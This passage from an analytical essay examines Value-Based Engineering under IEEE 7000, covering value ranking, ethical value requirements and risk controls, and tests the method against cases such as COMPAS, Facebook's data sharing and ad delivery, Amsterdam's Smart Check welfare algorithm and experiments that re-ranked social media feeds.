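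| Value disposition | A built-in feature that enables or inhibits a value | Encryption | A large green button that calls staff |
| Value bearer | The thing that carries the value | The computer system | The app |

Engineers can build only dispositions, meaning the potential for a value. A help button creates the potential for helpfulness, but the value appears only when a customer presses the button and somebody comes. The standard's term for a value quality is "value demonstrator", because the working group wanted to express that a core value shows itself in its qualities.

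Scheler also held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion, much as geometrical principles do, and that people perceive them through feeling. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a chief executive who thinks privacy is outdated. That opinion doesn't make the value disappear, and customers can still feel its loss. A team could probably use the vocabulary without accepting this theory, since it is still useful to distinguish a goal, such as privacy, from a sign that it has been reached and from the feature that helps to reach it.

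Feelings alone don't give a complete account of a value. People who worry about a voice assistant may mention secret recordings or the sale of their data, but few will mention data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, although European data protection law includes it. The Value Lead therefore uses law and philosophy to complete the account of each core value, a step called "conceptual analysis" that VBE borrows from VSD. For a risk tool, this step would bring in competing measures of fairness, such as predictive parity, which a defendant who finds a score unfair is unlikely to mention.

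### Ranking the values and deciding whether to build

Executives and stakeholder representatives next rank the core values by importance. Spiekermann and Winkler reproduce the standard's seven criteria, which in substance are these:

1. Stakeholders accept that the system will benefit society and do no needless harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people purely as tools for some other purpose.
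3. Its leaders can answer for the ranking by their own personal principles.
4. It keeps to any ethical principles it has already adopted.
5. It can make the ranking part of its business mission.
6. It protects the environment as far as possible.
7. It takes account of existing ethical guidelines.

The second and third criteria come from Immanuel Kant's duty ethics. In her German article, Spiekermann applies the second to a company that automates a process. If the only aim is to save money by getting rid of workers, the company is using them as mere tools and must rank profit below other values. If the aim is to make their work easier, profit can rank higher. She treats the seven criteria as equally important, which leaves no rule for cases where they conflict.

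Laws and human rights agreements limit how the team can rank the values. Even if the shop's customers cared more about help than privacy, the team would still have to rank privacy high enough for the app to comply with data protection law.

The order of the values affects what engineers build. When the telemedicine company's chief executive put equality first, the company planned a simple help desk that would store little patient data and quickly send people to a specialist. If knowledge had come first, as the researchers advised, the company would have needed a highly secure platform where doctors could share patient data and advise each other.

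Spiekermann and Winkler say that VBE doesn't trade core values off against each other. One reason is Scheler's belief that values have a natural order, in which the higher ones last longer, satisfy people more deeply and depend less on anything outside themselves. Respect ranks above efficiency, for example, because it makes sense to ask what efficiency is good for, while respect needs no further purpose.

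The other reason is practical. Early full-body airport scanners showed passengers' naked bodies, which seemed to force a choice between privacy and security. A later design showed only a stick figure, so staff could look for weapons without seeing the body. Passengers still had to raise their hands like suspects, and Spiekermann reports that a competitor gained business with a scanner that let passengers keep their hands down.

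Not every conflict has such a solution, and a ranking still determines which value gives way when time or money is short. Spiekermann and Winkler themselves wrote in 2020 that values sometimes contradict each other and that ranking them can require a trade-off. The later statement seems best read as advice to look hard for a design that serves both values before giving up part of either.

The leaders must then decide whether to build the system. Spiekermann says they should not invest if the likely harm outweighs the benefit, and she wants every team to consider that option seriously. If they go ahead, under VBE they should sign and publish a short statement of the values they have put first.

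### Requirements, threats and controls

For each pair of a core value and a value quality, the team writes one or more ethical value requirements (EVRs). An EVR is more concrete than a value quality but doesn't yet specify a technical solution. For privacy and informed consent, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that users must be able to give consent easily, with information they can find at once and a layperson can understand. The team should add minimum thresholds wherever it can. "Understandable to a layperson" might become a requirement that nine out of ten test users (an invented figure) can correctly say who will receive their data.

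Without thresholds, companies can meet a requirement in name only. Spiekermann and Winkler point to the consent forms many European companies use, which cover half the screen until the user agrees, and to the long legal texts behind them.

Some EVRs need no software. For example, a help button is useless if the shop has too few staff to answer it, so management has to hire more. For each of the other EVRs, the team identifies threats, which are anything that could prevent the system from meeting it. The team addresses each threat with a control, which can be a technical feature or an organisational rule, and then adds these controls to the ordinary technical requirements in the development plan.

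The depth of the analysis depends on what is at stake. When failure could damage someone's health, or when a regulator demands an impact assessment, the team works out how badly each group would suffer if the EVR were not met. It then judges which threats are realistic, chooses controls to match, and records the risk that remains. Spiekermann and Winkler don't insist on numerical probabilities, because nobody can calculate them for many social harms. For lesser matters, such as making a voice assistant sound comforting, Spiekermann's German article recommends ordinary prototypes and calls a full risk analysis excessive.

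The team enters all this in the value register, where a numbering system links each core value to its value qualities, EVRs, threats and controls. An engineer can follow the numbers from a feature back to the concern behind it. The register also records who took part and where they disagreed. Executives sign the ranking, and engineers sign for the risks they accept. Spiekermann and Winkler contrast this with Volkswagen, where it took months to find out who had decided to build the software that misrepresented cars' emissions. They add that the team should reconsider any decision nobody wants to sign.

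After release, the organisation checks whether the controls work and asks stakeholders about effects it missed. It takes any newly discovered value back to the ranking stage and writes another EVR for any new value quality. VBE therefore includes repair, although its advocates emphasise the early steps more.

### VSD and lists of principles

VBE and VSD both consider indirect stakeholders, use conceptual analysis and revisit earlier steps. The main difference is that VBE leaves less to the people using it. VSD researchers arrange their work fairly freely and don't commit to one ethical theory. Spiekermann and Winkler say that in practice many of them simply think about harms and benefits, which amounts to an informal utilitarianism. VBE adds the questions about character and duty to widen the search for values. It also ranks competing values, whereas VSD tries to balance them. Spiekermann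 and Winkler admit that VBE's stricter procedure takes more time and paperwork.

Spiekermann more often criticizes lists of principles. She cites a review of 84 such lists for AI by Anna Jobin and colleagues, in which the most common values were transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. She thinks systems would improve if engineers took these five seriously, but that such lists leave out much of what matters in a particular setting. In 2017, when a user said they were sad, Amazon's Alexa answered that it wished it had arms to cuddle them, while the Russian company Yandex's assistant answered that nobody had said life was fun. Choosing between those answers involves weighing compassion and toughness, which are not among the five values.

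Spiekermann also argues that lists can mislead. One group of students at WU Vienna read a list that included privacy before analysing the shop's location-tracking system, and named privacy as its most important ethical problem. Another group read no list but visited the shop and talked to its elderly customers. They concluded that helpfulness mattered most, and that customers cared less about privacy if they got real help in return. The comparison is suggestive, but the visit, rather than the absence of a list, may explain the difference. A group that read the list and then visited the shop might also have concluded that helpfulness mattered most.

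According to Technology and Society, it was clear from the start that the standard would need a bottom-up search for values because the working group drew on VSD. The standard still uses lists. The fourth and seventh ranking criteria bring them in after the search, and an annex lists typical ethical values.

### Two illustrations

Suppose that a county is planning a risk tool to advise judges on release before trial, and that a company is planning a ranked feed for a network of neighbourhood groups. One entry in each value register might look like this:

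| | Risk tool | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder's worry | A mother says her son has stayed out of trouble but will look dangerous because of where they live. | A member says she joined for local news and keeps getting drawn into quarrels. |
| Core value | Fairness | Autonomy |
| Value quality | Equal protection from mistaken high-risk labels | Seeing posts one would choose on reflection |
| EVR | False positive rates differ by no more than 5 percentage points between ethnic groups. | In a monthly blind test, members rate posts from the ranked feed at least as highly, on average, as posts from a chronological one. |
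| Threat | Neighbourhood works as a proxy variable for ethnicity. | A heavy weight on predicted comments favours posts that start quarrels. |
| Control | Fit the formula again without neighbourhood, and test each group before release and every year afterwards. | Cap the weight on comments, and block any change of weights that fails the test. |

The county would choose the more thorough risk analysis, since someone can lose their liberty because of a mistaken label. Its EVR needs to specify how many people a test must cover before anyone can run one, because chance can produce a gap between groups when the test covers few people. Suppose the tool gives high scores to 30 per cent of the people who don't reoffend in each of two groups, so there is no real gap. If the county tests 500 such people from each group, chance alone will produce a gap of more than five percentage points in about 8 per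 cent of tests. With 2,000 from each group, this will happen less than once in 1,000 tests. A small county could find it difficult to test enough people.

The test also requires information about ethnicity. The Dutch probation service chose not to record it in OxRec, which made this kind of check harder. The county could keep the information in a separate file that only the testers can open, but it would need a further EVR to protect the file. Testers also have to wait two years to find out who reoffends within two years, so the test before release has to rely on old cases, perhaps from a time when the police worked differently.

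The feed's blind test, which resembles Milli and colleagues' experiment on Twitter, can produce results within days, but it covers only part of autonomy. A feed could pass the test by catering to its readers' preferences, for instance by dropping posts from the other political side, as the feed those researchers built from users' ratings did. The team would need another value quality, such as contact with opposing views, and a matching EVR. Outsiders who buy comments to push their posts up the feed are a separate threat that needs a different control.

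Any threshold can be a poor measure of the value it represents, as Facebook's points were. Spiekermann accepts that nobody can reliably measure core values directly. She and Winkler recommend collecting people's accounts of their experience as well as figures. These accounts would help the feed's designers notice a problem that the ratings miss, as long as the designers have the authority to change the test.

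### When the conflict is inside one value

The conceptual analysis would probably add two more value qualities to fairness in the risk tool. High-risk labels should be correct equally often in each group, and the tool should miss the same share of reoffenders in each. Each quality would get its own EVR, but Chouldechova proved that an imperfect tool can't be exactly equal on all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates.

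Ranking the core values doesn't help the team choose among the three EVRs, because all three come from fairness. IEEE 7000 leaves that choice to the team. The stick figure removed the scanners' conflict, but a better design would remove this one only if it predicted almost perfectly.

In practice the team might settle the conflict through its thresholds. For example, the two groups might have the base rates in ProPublica's data, 51 and 39 per cent, and the tool might miss about 40 per cent of reoffenders and be correct about 60 per cent of the time when it labels someone high-risk. If the team allows the groups to differ by five points on each measure, it can't satisfy all three EVRs, because the false positive rates are 6.5 points apart even when the other two measures differ by the full five points in the directions that help most. If the team allows six points, the EVRs become compatible,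 and the register would contain no conflict even though the team had traded some of each kind of fairness for the others. A reader could see this only if the register explained why the threshold was six points and not five.

Alternatively, the Value Lead could sort the values differently, perhaps putting protection from mistaken labels under liberty and a low rate of missed reoffenders under public safety. The executives could then rank one above the other as usual. But the result would depend on how the Value Lead had named the clusters, and the stakeholders might not realise how much this mattered. The seven criteria give some help in choosing. For instance, the ban on treating people as mere tools seems to favour defendants who would be locked up by mistake to make others safer. Victims' representatives could reply that the first criterion, about needless harm, favours them, and the criteria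 have equal weight.

### When the business purpose comes first

Suppose the company that runs the feed earns its money from advertising, and investors have already approved a plan based on how long members stay. A trial of the cap on comments succeeds because members like their posts better, but they spend 4 per cent less time on the site. The second criterion counts against keeping the old weights, because the company would be using its members' quarrels mainly to sell advertisements. Under the fifth, leaders must make the ranking part of the business mission, which they can't do without changing the plan.

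The leaders who must resolve this answer to the investors. Spiekermann and Winkler say that executives should not impose a ranking by "brute force", and that stakeholder representatives must truly consent to it. They learned from their telemedicine case that managers are less willing to change their priorities once the purpose of the business is fixed. In 2020 they thought VBE advisable only at an early stage, or for a company in such serious ethical trouble that it was ready to turn its business around.

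The standard is more permissive and lets organisations repeat the analysis for running systems that cause ethical problems. For an established feed, however, choosing not to invest would mean switching off the ranking or finding another source of income. The company could instead lower the threshold in the EVR until the old weights passed. The register would record the change and who approved it, but members and regulators would learn of it only if the company let them see the entry.

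## Repairs after release compared with values set before it

Advocates of VBE need to show that careful planning prevents harm that companies could not repair as well, or as cheaply, after release. A direct test would compare two similar systems, one planned around values and one corrected after release, and count the people each had hurt. None of the studies below does that. Regulators and outside researchers have measured the effects of several repairs on real people or real records, but in VBE's own studies, researchers count the ideas people have before anyone builds anything.

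### Moving the cutoffs

The simplest repair to a risk tool is to change the score at which a defendant counts as high risk, without changing the formula. If the tool wrongly flags Black defendants more often than white ones, a court can raise the cutoff for Black defendants until the false positive rates match. The court needs no new questionnaire and can make the change in an afternoon. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how such a change would affect public safety.

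They imagine a court that wants to prevent violent crime but also counts every detention as a cost. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let *c* be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. If *d* is 1 for a defendant whom the court detains and 0 for everyone else, the average benefit of the court's policy is

$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[d\,(p-c)\right]$$

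Detaining someone adds to the total if *p* is above *c* and subtracts from it if *p* is below. The best policy is therefore to detain everyone whose *p* is above *c* and nobody else, regardless of race. A court that would detain four people to prevent one violent crime has a *c* of 0.25 and should set its cutoff at a 25 per cent risk.

A single cutoff can produce unequal false positive rates even when the groups have the same average risk, if one group has more people at the extremes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a court that requires equal false positive rates does best with a separate cutoff for each group. Under any other rule, the court detains some low-risk people and releases some riskier people from the same group. It could instead release those low-risk people and detain the riskier ones, keeping the number of wrongful detentions constant. Because the low-risk people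 are more likely to be harmless, the court could detain more people than it released, and the extra detainees would all be people who would have committed a violent crime.

To estimate the downside of fairness rules, the researchers built a risk score without race, using ProPublica's data on 3,377 Broward defendants. It ranked people slightly better than COMPAS did. They then simulated a court that detains 30 per cent of defendants and compared three fairness rules with a single cutoff.

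| Rule | Detainees whom a single cutoff would have released | Extra violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Same share of each race detained | 17% | 9% |
| Same share of each race detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the court would have detained 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants under the single cutoff. Separate cutoffs are a repair that removes this gap, but they also raise violent crime by 7 per cent and lead the court to detain some people it would otherwise have released.

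I would treat the 7 per cent as a rough figure. It is based on arrests, and the researchers may have selected defendants in a way that repeated the follow-up mistake Barenstein later found in ProPublica's work. The simulation also fixes the share of people detained. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a county could supervise people or offer them social services instead of detaining them, which might reduce crime without changing the cutoff.

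Repairing a risk score has a different downside when a high score brings help. *Case Study* (2020) describes a project that used predictions to offer social services to people likely to commit further minor offences. Hispanic people were under-represented among the 150 people with the highest scores, so the team explored slightly different cutoffs for each ethnic group. One way to measure the cost of this change is by the number of extra places the programme would need, which a city can pay for.

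Legal scholars disagree about when American law allows separate cutoffs for ethnic groups. Moving a cutoff also does nothing about a secret formula, a wrong answer on the questionnaire or uneven policing.

### Closing off friends' data

Facebook's repair of the interface that Kogan used was more complete, because an app like his could no longer collect data on its users' friends. But the repair took full effect only in the spring of 2015, more than three years after the FTC objected, and it did not affect the data that developers had already copied. According to the Department of Justice, Facebook also privately let more than two dozen favoured developers keep their access longer, some until June 2018.

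The larger repair came in July 2019, when the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a new 20-year order. The order requires Facebook to cut off developers who do not certify that they follow its rules or who cannot justify the data they request. Zuckerberg must personally certify Facebook's compliance every quarter, and an outside assessor examines the company's privacy programme. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before releasing it, and document its decisions.

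That last duty is close to what VBE recommends, although it covers only privacy. A regulator imposed this early design work on Facebook as a repair because the company had not done it voluntarily. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company of not fully complying. It said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and some developers had kept getting data about people who had stopped using their apps. Meta called the accusation a political stunt. If the FTC is right, requiring a company to think ahead does not ensure that it does so well.

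The two delays also had different causes. The Dutch probation service did not know that its OxRec formulas were swapped, whereas Facebook knew about the sharing of friends' data and chose to continue it. Better foresight might have shortened the Dutch delay but would have done little to shorten Facebook's.

### Skewed delivery of housing and job advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advertisement, but Facebook decides which of those people see it. The company's first repairs dealt only with the advertiser's choice. In 2016, ProPublica's reporters placed housing advertisements that excluded people with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook then banned certain targeting options for housing advertisements, and in a later settlement agreed to end targeting by age, gender and some kinds of location in advertisements for housing, jobs and credit.

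Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested what happens when the advertiser doesn't discriminate. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook advertisements and gave the ones they compared the same target audience. Facebook fills each advertising space through an automatic auction, and the winner depends on both the bid and how relevant Facebook predicts the advertisement will be to the user.

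Both parts of the auction skewed the results. Identical advertisements reached an audience that was over 55 per cent male when the budget was very low and under 45 per cent male when it was high, probably because advertisers compete harder for women and a small budget loses those auctions. The content mattered far more. With the same targeting, the most extreme results for job advertisements were these:

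- jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white
- supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 per cent female
- jobs with taxi companies reached an audience that was 75 per cent Black.

The audiences for housing advertisements also varied, from just over half Black to more than 72 per cent.

Users might have caused this themselves by clicking on some advertisements more than others. To check, Ali and colleagues made the pictures more than 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the advertisements differently depending on the hidden picture, so its software was predicting from the image alone who would be interested. An employer who had followed all the new rules on targeting could not have prevented this or easily noticed it.

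These figures describe only the researchers' own advertisements and can't establish how Facebook delivers job advertisements in general. But other researchers had already suggested that delivery might be skewed, so Facebook could have looked for the problem before outsiders paid for advertisements to test for it.

In June 2022 Meta settled a case with the Department of Justice over housing advertisements. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a system to correct the skew in who saw the advertisements, which it launched in January 2023. After an advertisement has had a number of views, the system estimates the mix of its viewers by sex and ethnicity. Meta doesn't ask American users for their ethnicity, so the system infers it statistically from surnames and places of residence. It then compares this mix with that of everyone who was eligible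 to see the advertisement, and raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer.

If half of the eligible people are women but women account for 62 per cent of the views, the gap is 12 percentage points. By the end of 2023 Meta had to keep this gap to 10 points or less for sex in 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements, and for estimated ethnicity in 81 per cent. Guidehouse, the consultancy that checked the figures, reported that Meta was meeting its targets. A court was to oversee the settlement until June 2026.

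In a less favourable outside evaluation in 2025, Basileal Imana, Korolova and two colleagues ran their own advertisements and found that the system narrowed the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget advertised a home to fewer people. The settlement counts views rather than people, and Meta could comply by showing an advertisement less to the favoured group without showing it more to anyone else. The researchers tested a simpler method that reached more people in every group for less money, which suggests that the extra cost came from Meta's particular repair and was avoidable.

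More than six years passed between ProPublica's first report and the introduction of a system that dealt with ad delivery. Nobody knows how many people missed out on a flat or a job in the meantime. The settlement applies only in the United States. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex when it showed job advertisements to Dutch users.

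### What VBE's own studies counted

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) contains the most detailed test of VBE's three ethical questions. Bednar and Spiekermann recruited 71 master's students of information systems. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers modelled on the delivery company Foodora, and 24 worked on an invented smart teddy bear. The other 35, in 18 teams, worked on a real telemedicine start-up, whose chief executive came to present it.

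All of them began with product roadmapping, a common business technique for planning a product's features from technical trends, competitors and users' presumed needs. They then had six hours of teaching on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and answered a question about the same product based on each theory. Coders sorted more than 2,000 ideas into categories. They counted an idea only the first time a student or team had it, so ideas already in the roadmap did not count again for the ethical questions.

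| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Classes of value covered, such as social or technical | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The differences are very large, even though the rule about repeated ideas put the ethical questions at a disadvantage. A team that has thought of ten possible harms is presumably more likely to prevent one than a team that has thought of none.

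In other ways the comparison favours VBE. The utilitarian question explicitly asked about harm and the roadmapping task did not, so the contrast between zero and ten may mostly be because people list harms when asked. The tasks also always came in the same order, so by the time the students reached the ethical questions, they had already studied the product once and received twice as much teaching. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that the fixed order calls for caution. A harder test would give another group the same amount of time and simply ask what could go wrong.

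The separate results for the three questions suggest how VBE might do in such a test. The utilitarian question, which is fairly close to asking what could go wrong, produced 9.3 ideas about values. Virtue ethics added 5.9 and duty ethics 2.5, and fewer of the other students had thought of these additional ideas. The less familiar theories therefore seem to widen the search, although the students always answered those questions last. Few of the ideas from any of the three questions concerned environmental effects, which made up about 1 per cent of the ideas about values.

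Some of the students working on the courier app mentioned exhaustion and powerlessness among the couriers, and Foodora was later in the news for low wages and tough policies. The match is encouraging, but Foodora was already operating when the students analysed its service, so they may have been describing problems they had seen or read about.

In 2020, Spiekermann and Winkler reported 467 possible effects on values for the telemedicine start-up, 214 negative and 253 positive, compared with 12 values in the company's own business plan. Some were far from obvious. For example, doctors who rank one another might become competitive or dishonest, and patients might lie on video to get a sick note, but shy patients might find it easier to ask for help. In their 2022 article, however, Spiekermann and Winkler gave the totals for a Viennese telemedicine start-up as 54 negative and 63 positive, and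 said that innovation management students had found them. Bednar and Spiekermann's figures imply a third total, of about 497 ideas from the ethical questions.

These are probably counts of the same exercise by different rules. The 2022 article calls the 54 violations "unique", so the higher figures may include the same worry from several teams. None of the totals is a good comparison for the 12 values in the business plan, because each combines the work of many people. On average, a team found nearly eight ideas about values with the roadmap and then about 19 with the ethical questions.

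The evidence from larger organisations is thinner. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* says that UNICEF and BMW "successfully tested" the standard, and that a related UNICEF project for young Africans won an award in 2023. It does not explain what would have counted as failure or give any figures for harm.

The people who ran these studies also had a stake in the results. Spiekermann co-wrote the articles and supervised Bednar's Vienna doctorate, *Bridging ethics and technology design* (2023). This is normal for a young method, but it makes the missing comparison with a simpler question more important.

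A test of a related method, done outside Vienna, had a similar limitation. In *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lazo (2020) broke fairness down into 36 norms and asked 12 people to apply them to an imaginary loan-approval system. The participants wrote an average of 3.75 requirements and found the method useful, especially for reflecting on fairness, but their ratings fell as they moved through the tasks. Like the studies of VBE, this test shows that a structured method makes people think, but not that it prevents harm. The method prevents harm only if a company acts on the resulting idea, its control works, and the harm would otherwise have happened.

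### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further and tried its system, Smart Check, on real people. The program was designed to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, a job the city's caseworkers were doing. The city did not use VBE, but it did many of the same things. It made fairness an aim from the start, chose a measure for it, consulted the people affected and commissioned privacy and human rights assessments. It had good reason to be careful, since the national government had resigned in 2021 after officials, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

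The journalists investigating the project had unusually good access. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the program on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out age, gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxy variables such as postcodes.

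In the autumn of 2021 city staff took the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the staff to use fewer variables and to drop age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It added that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

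Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes counts for the first version of the program, so readers can compare the city's measure of fairness with others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
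| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. As in the COMPAS dispute, the apparent bias depends on the measure, and the program looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The city may not have noticed a weakness in its chosen measure, which can be equal for both groups even when applicants with nothing wrong in their applications are flagged at different rates. The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in this sample deserved investigation. If the city had brought both groups to 13.7 per cent on this measure, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in the application would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one.

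In tests on recent applications, the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The data scientists corrected this by changing the weight of past cases in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they reduced the weight of non-Western applicants and increased that of Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other cases. The gap almost disappeared on the city's measure. But the correction made things worse for parents, which the city had not checked for.

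In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the program. The program flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. It was also biased again, but in the opposite direction, against Dutch applicants and women. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on a contract with Deloitte.

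Lighthouse Reports thinks the program flagged too many people because its cutoff was too low, which the city could have corrected. The cutoff was too low because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If half of the applicants were women and the program wrongly flagged one applicant in ten (an invented rate), a gap at least that large would appear in nearly one pilot in five even if the program treated men and women alike.

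Both sides can cite the case. Years of attention to fairness did not produce a fair program, and only a trial on real applicants revealed how it would behave. But because the city had decided in advance what to measure, it found the problem within months and after 1,600 applications, whereas OxRec ran for more than seven years before it was suspended. The Participation Council had recommended stopping a year before the pilot, when doing so would have cost far less. The standard's first criterion for ranking values, that stakeholders accept a system as good for society, would have given the council's objection more force.

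Stopping Smart Check also did harm. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others in the city's own test. Some of the program's staff had wanted another year to repair it. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the program, still lists fairer treatment and fewer needless investigations as the program's advantages, although it now gives the program's status as "out of use".

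### Feeds re-ranked to reduce hostility

Social media feeds offer a better chance to measure whether a stated value changes what happens to people, because researchers can alter the ranking for some users and not others. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign and published the results in *Science* in November 2025. They didn't need the company's cooperation because the 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as the pages loaded.

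The researchers first listed eight signs of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes that they wanted less of, such as support for political violence, and had a language model check political posts for them. If a post showed at least four, the extension moved it down the feed for one group and up for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were not reordered.

After ten days, people who had seen less of this material felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who had seen more of it felt about 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare the change with about three years of the usual trend in American polarisation. They found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans. Two points is a small shift for one person, and nobody knows whether it would last. The participants had also agreed to let researchers alter their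 feeds. Still, the experiment measured an effect on people's attitudes, which none of VBE's own studies has done.

Choosing the signs is a value judgement. An angry post about a politician who really has broken the law could show several of them, and moving it down the feed would protect the politician as well as the reader. A team using VBE would have to discuss this with stakeholders, including people who think anger is sometimes justified.

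A larger project, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, invited teams to submit their own ranking programs and tested five of them on Facebook, X and Reddit around the same election. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, led the project, and he and his colleagues have reported results for about 9,400 people. On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly more bad experiences on social media.

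In both experiments, the researchers decided what they wanted from a feed before designing the ranking, but they were repairing networks that had been running for well over a decade. The experiments therefore support defining a value precisely and testing for it, but not the claim that this has to happen before release. The companies would still have to adopt such a ranking, as Facebook did with its temporary measures during the 2020 election. In Stray's experiment, time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, and time on X rose slightly. Changes this small might still matter to a company that sells advertisements to billions of people, though few users would notice them.

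## Whether the cases support the method

The step from the failures of risk tools and social networks to VBE depends on five premises:

1. The systems harmed people.
2. Design choices caused the harm.
3. A structured search for values would have revealed the harm before release.
4. The people in charge would have acted on what it revealed.
5. Acting before release would have been better than repairing the system later.

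Four systems have left enough evidence to test these premises.

| | COMPAS | OxRec | Facebook's sharing of friends' data | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | Unequal errors, unknown effect on sentences | Faulty scores, unknown effect on sentences | Loss of privacy, no known effect on votes | Angrier feeds, disputed effect on politics |
| 2. Design as cause | Partly | Mostly, through the Dutch adaptation | Yes | Partly |
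| 3. Search would have revealed it | Probably | Postcodes yes, coding errors no | Facebook already knew | Partly |
| 4. Leaders would have acted | Unknown | Mixed record | No | Doubtful |
| 5. Early action better | Unproven | For some faults | Yes | Unproven |

No system supports all five premises. Facebook's sharing of friends' data comes closest, but it does not support the fourth, because Facebook continued the practice after a regulator objected.

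### Harm and its causes

Spiekermann's charges about misled judges and manipulated votes have the weakest evidence in the two cases. Every recheck has found the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates, but nobody has counted the Broward defendants whom a judge treated differently because of it. A critic could say that the first premise fails without such a count. The best reply is that some wrongs don't depend on a measurable effect. A defendant who can't find out how a company calculated his score has a grievance even if the judge ignores the score. So does a Facebook user whose likes went to a political consultancy that used them ineffectively. Advocates of VBE would have a stronger argument if they started from these wrongs and dropped the claim about votes.

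The second premise faces the objection that much of the harm starts outside the software. Arrest records depend on where the police patrol, and a feed's weights depend on how the company earns money. Simon and colleagues cite a warning that technical adjustments can leave the social, political and economic sources of unfairness unchanged. They conclude that societies have to remedy existing injustices as well as biased programs.

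Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues developed this objection in a 2019 paper, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists usually treat a program as a self-contained part with inputs and outputs, and then try to make that part fair. Selbst and colleagues, who used risk tools as their main example, described five "traps" in this habit:

- **Framing** means leaving out something on which fairness depends, such as the judge who reads the score.
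- **Portability** means moving a tool to a setting for which nobody designed it, as the Dutch probation service did with a Swedish formula.
- **Formalism** means treating a mathematical measure as the whole of fairness, which also includes things like a proper hearing.
- **Ripple effects** are changes in the behaviour of people around the tool, such as officers who stop trusting their own judgement.
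- **Solutionism** means overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no technology.

As described, VBE does fairly well here because teams study the setting, monitor it after release, write requirements for organisations as well as software, and consider not building the system. It is more vulnerable to formalism, since an EVR with a numerical threshold itself replaces a value with a formal measure.

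A design team can't redirect police patrols, but a team that knows patrols are uneven can predict a different outcome or refuse to sell the tool. In the court cases, it is therefore more accurate to say that designers allowed bias than that they caused it. The agencies using the tools also made some of the decisions. Broward County chose to use COMPAS before trial, and the Dutch probation service made OxRec's worst mistakes while adapting it. An argument addressed to software companies leaves out these agencies, which needed their own analysis at least as much as the companies did.

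The business model is a different kind of outside cause, because Spiekermann wants VBE to influence the "value proposition" at the centre of the business plan. That answers the objection for a company still writing its plan, but not for one with billions of users and an established advertising business.

### What a search would have found

Everyone who now says that designers could have foreseen these harms already knows that they happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

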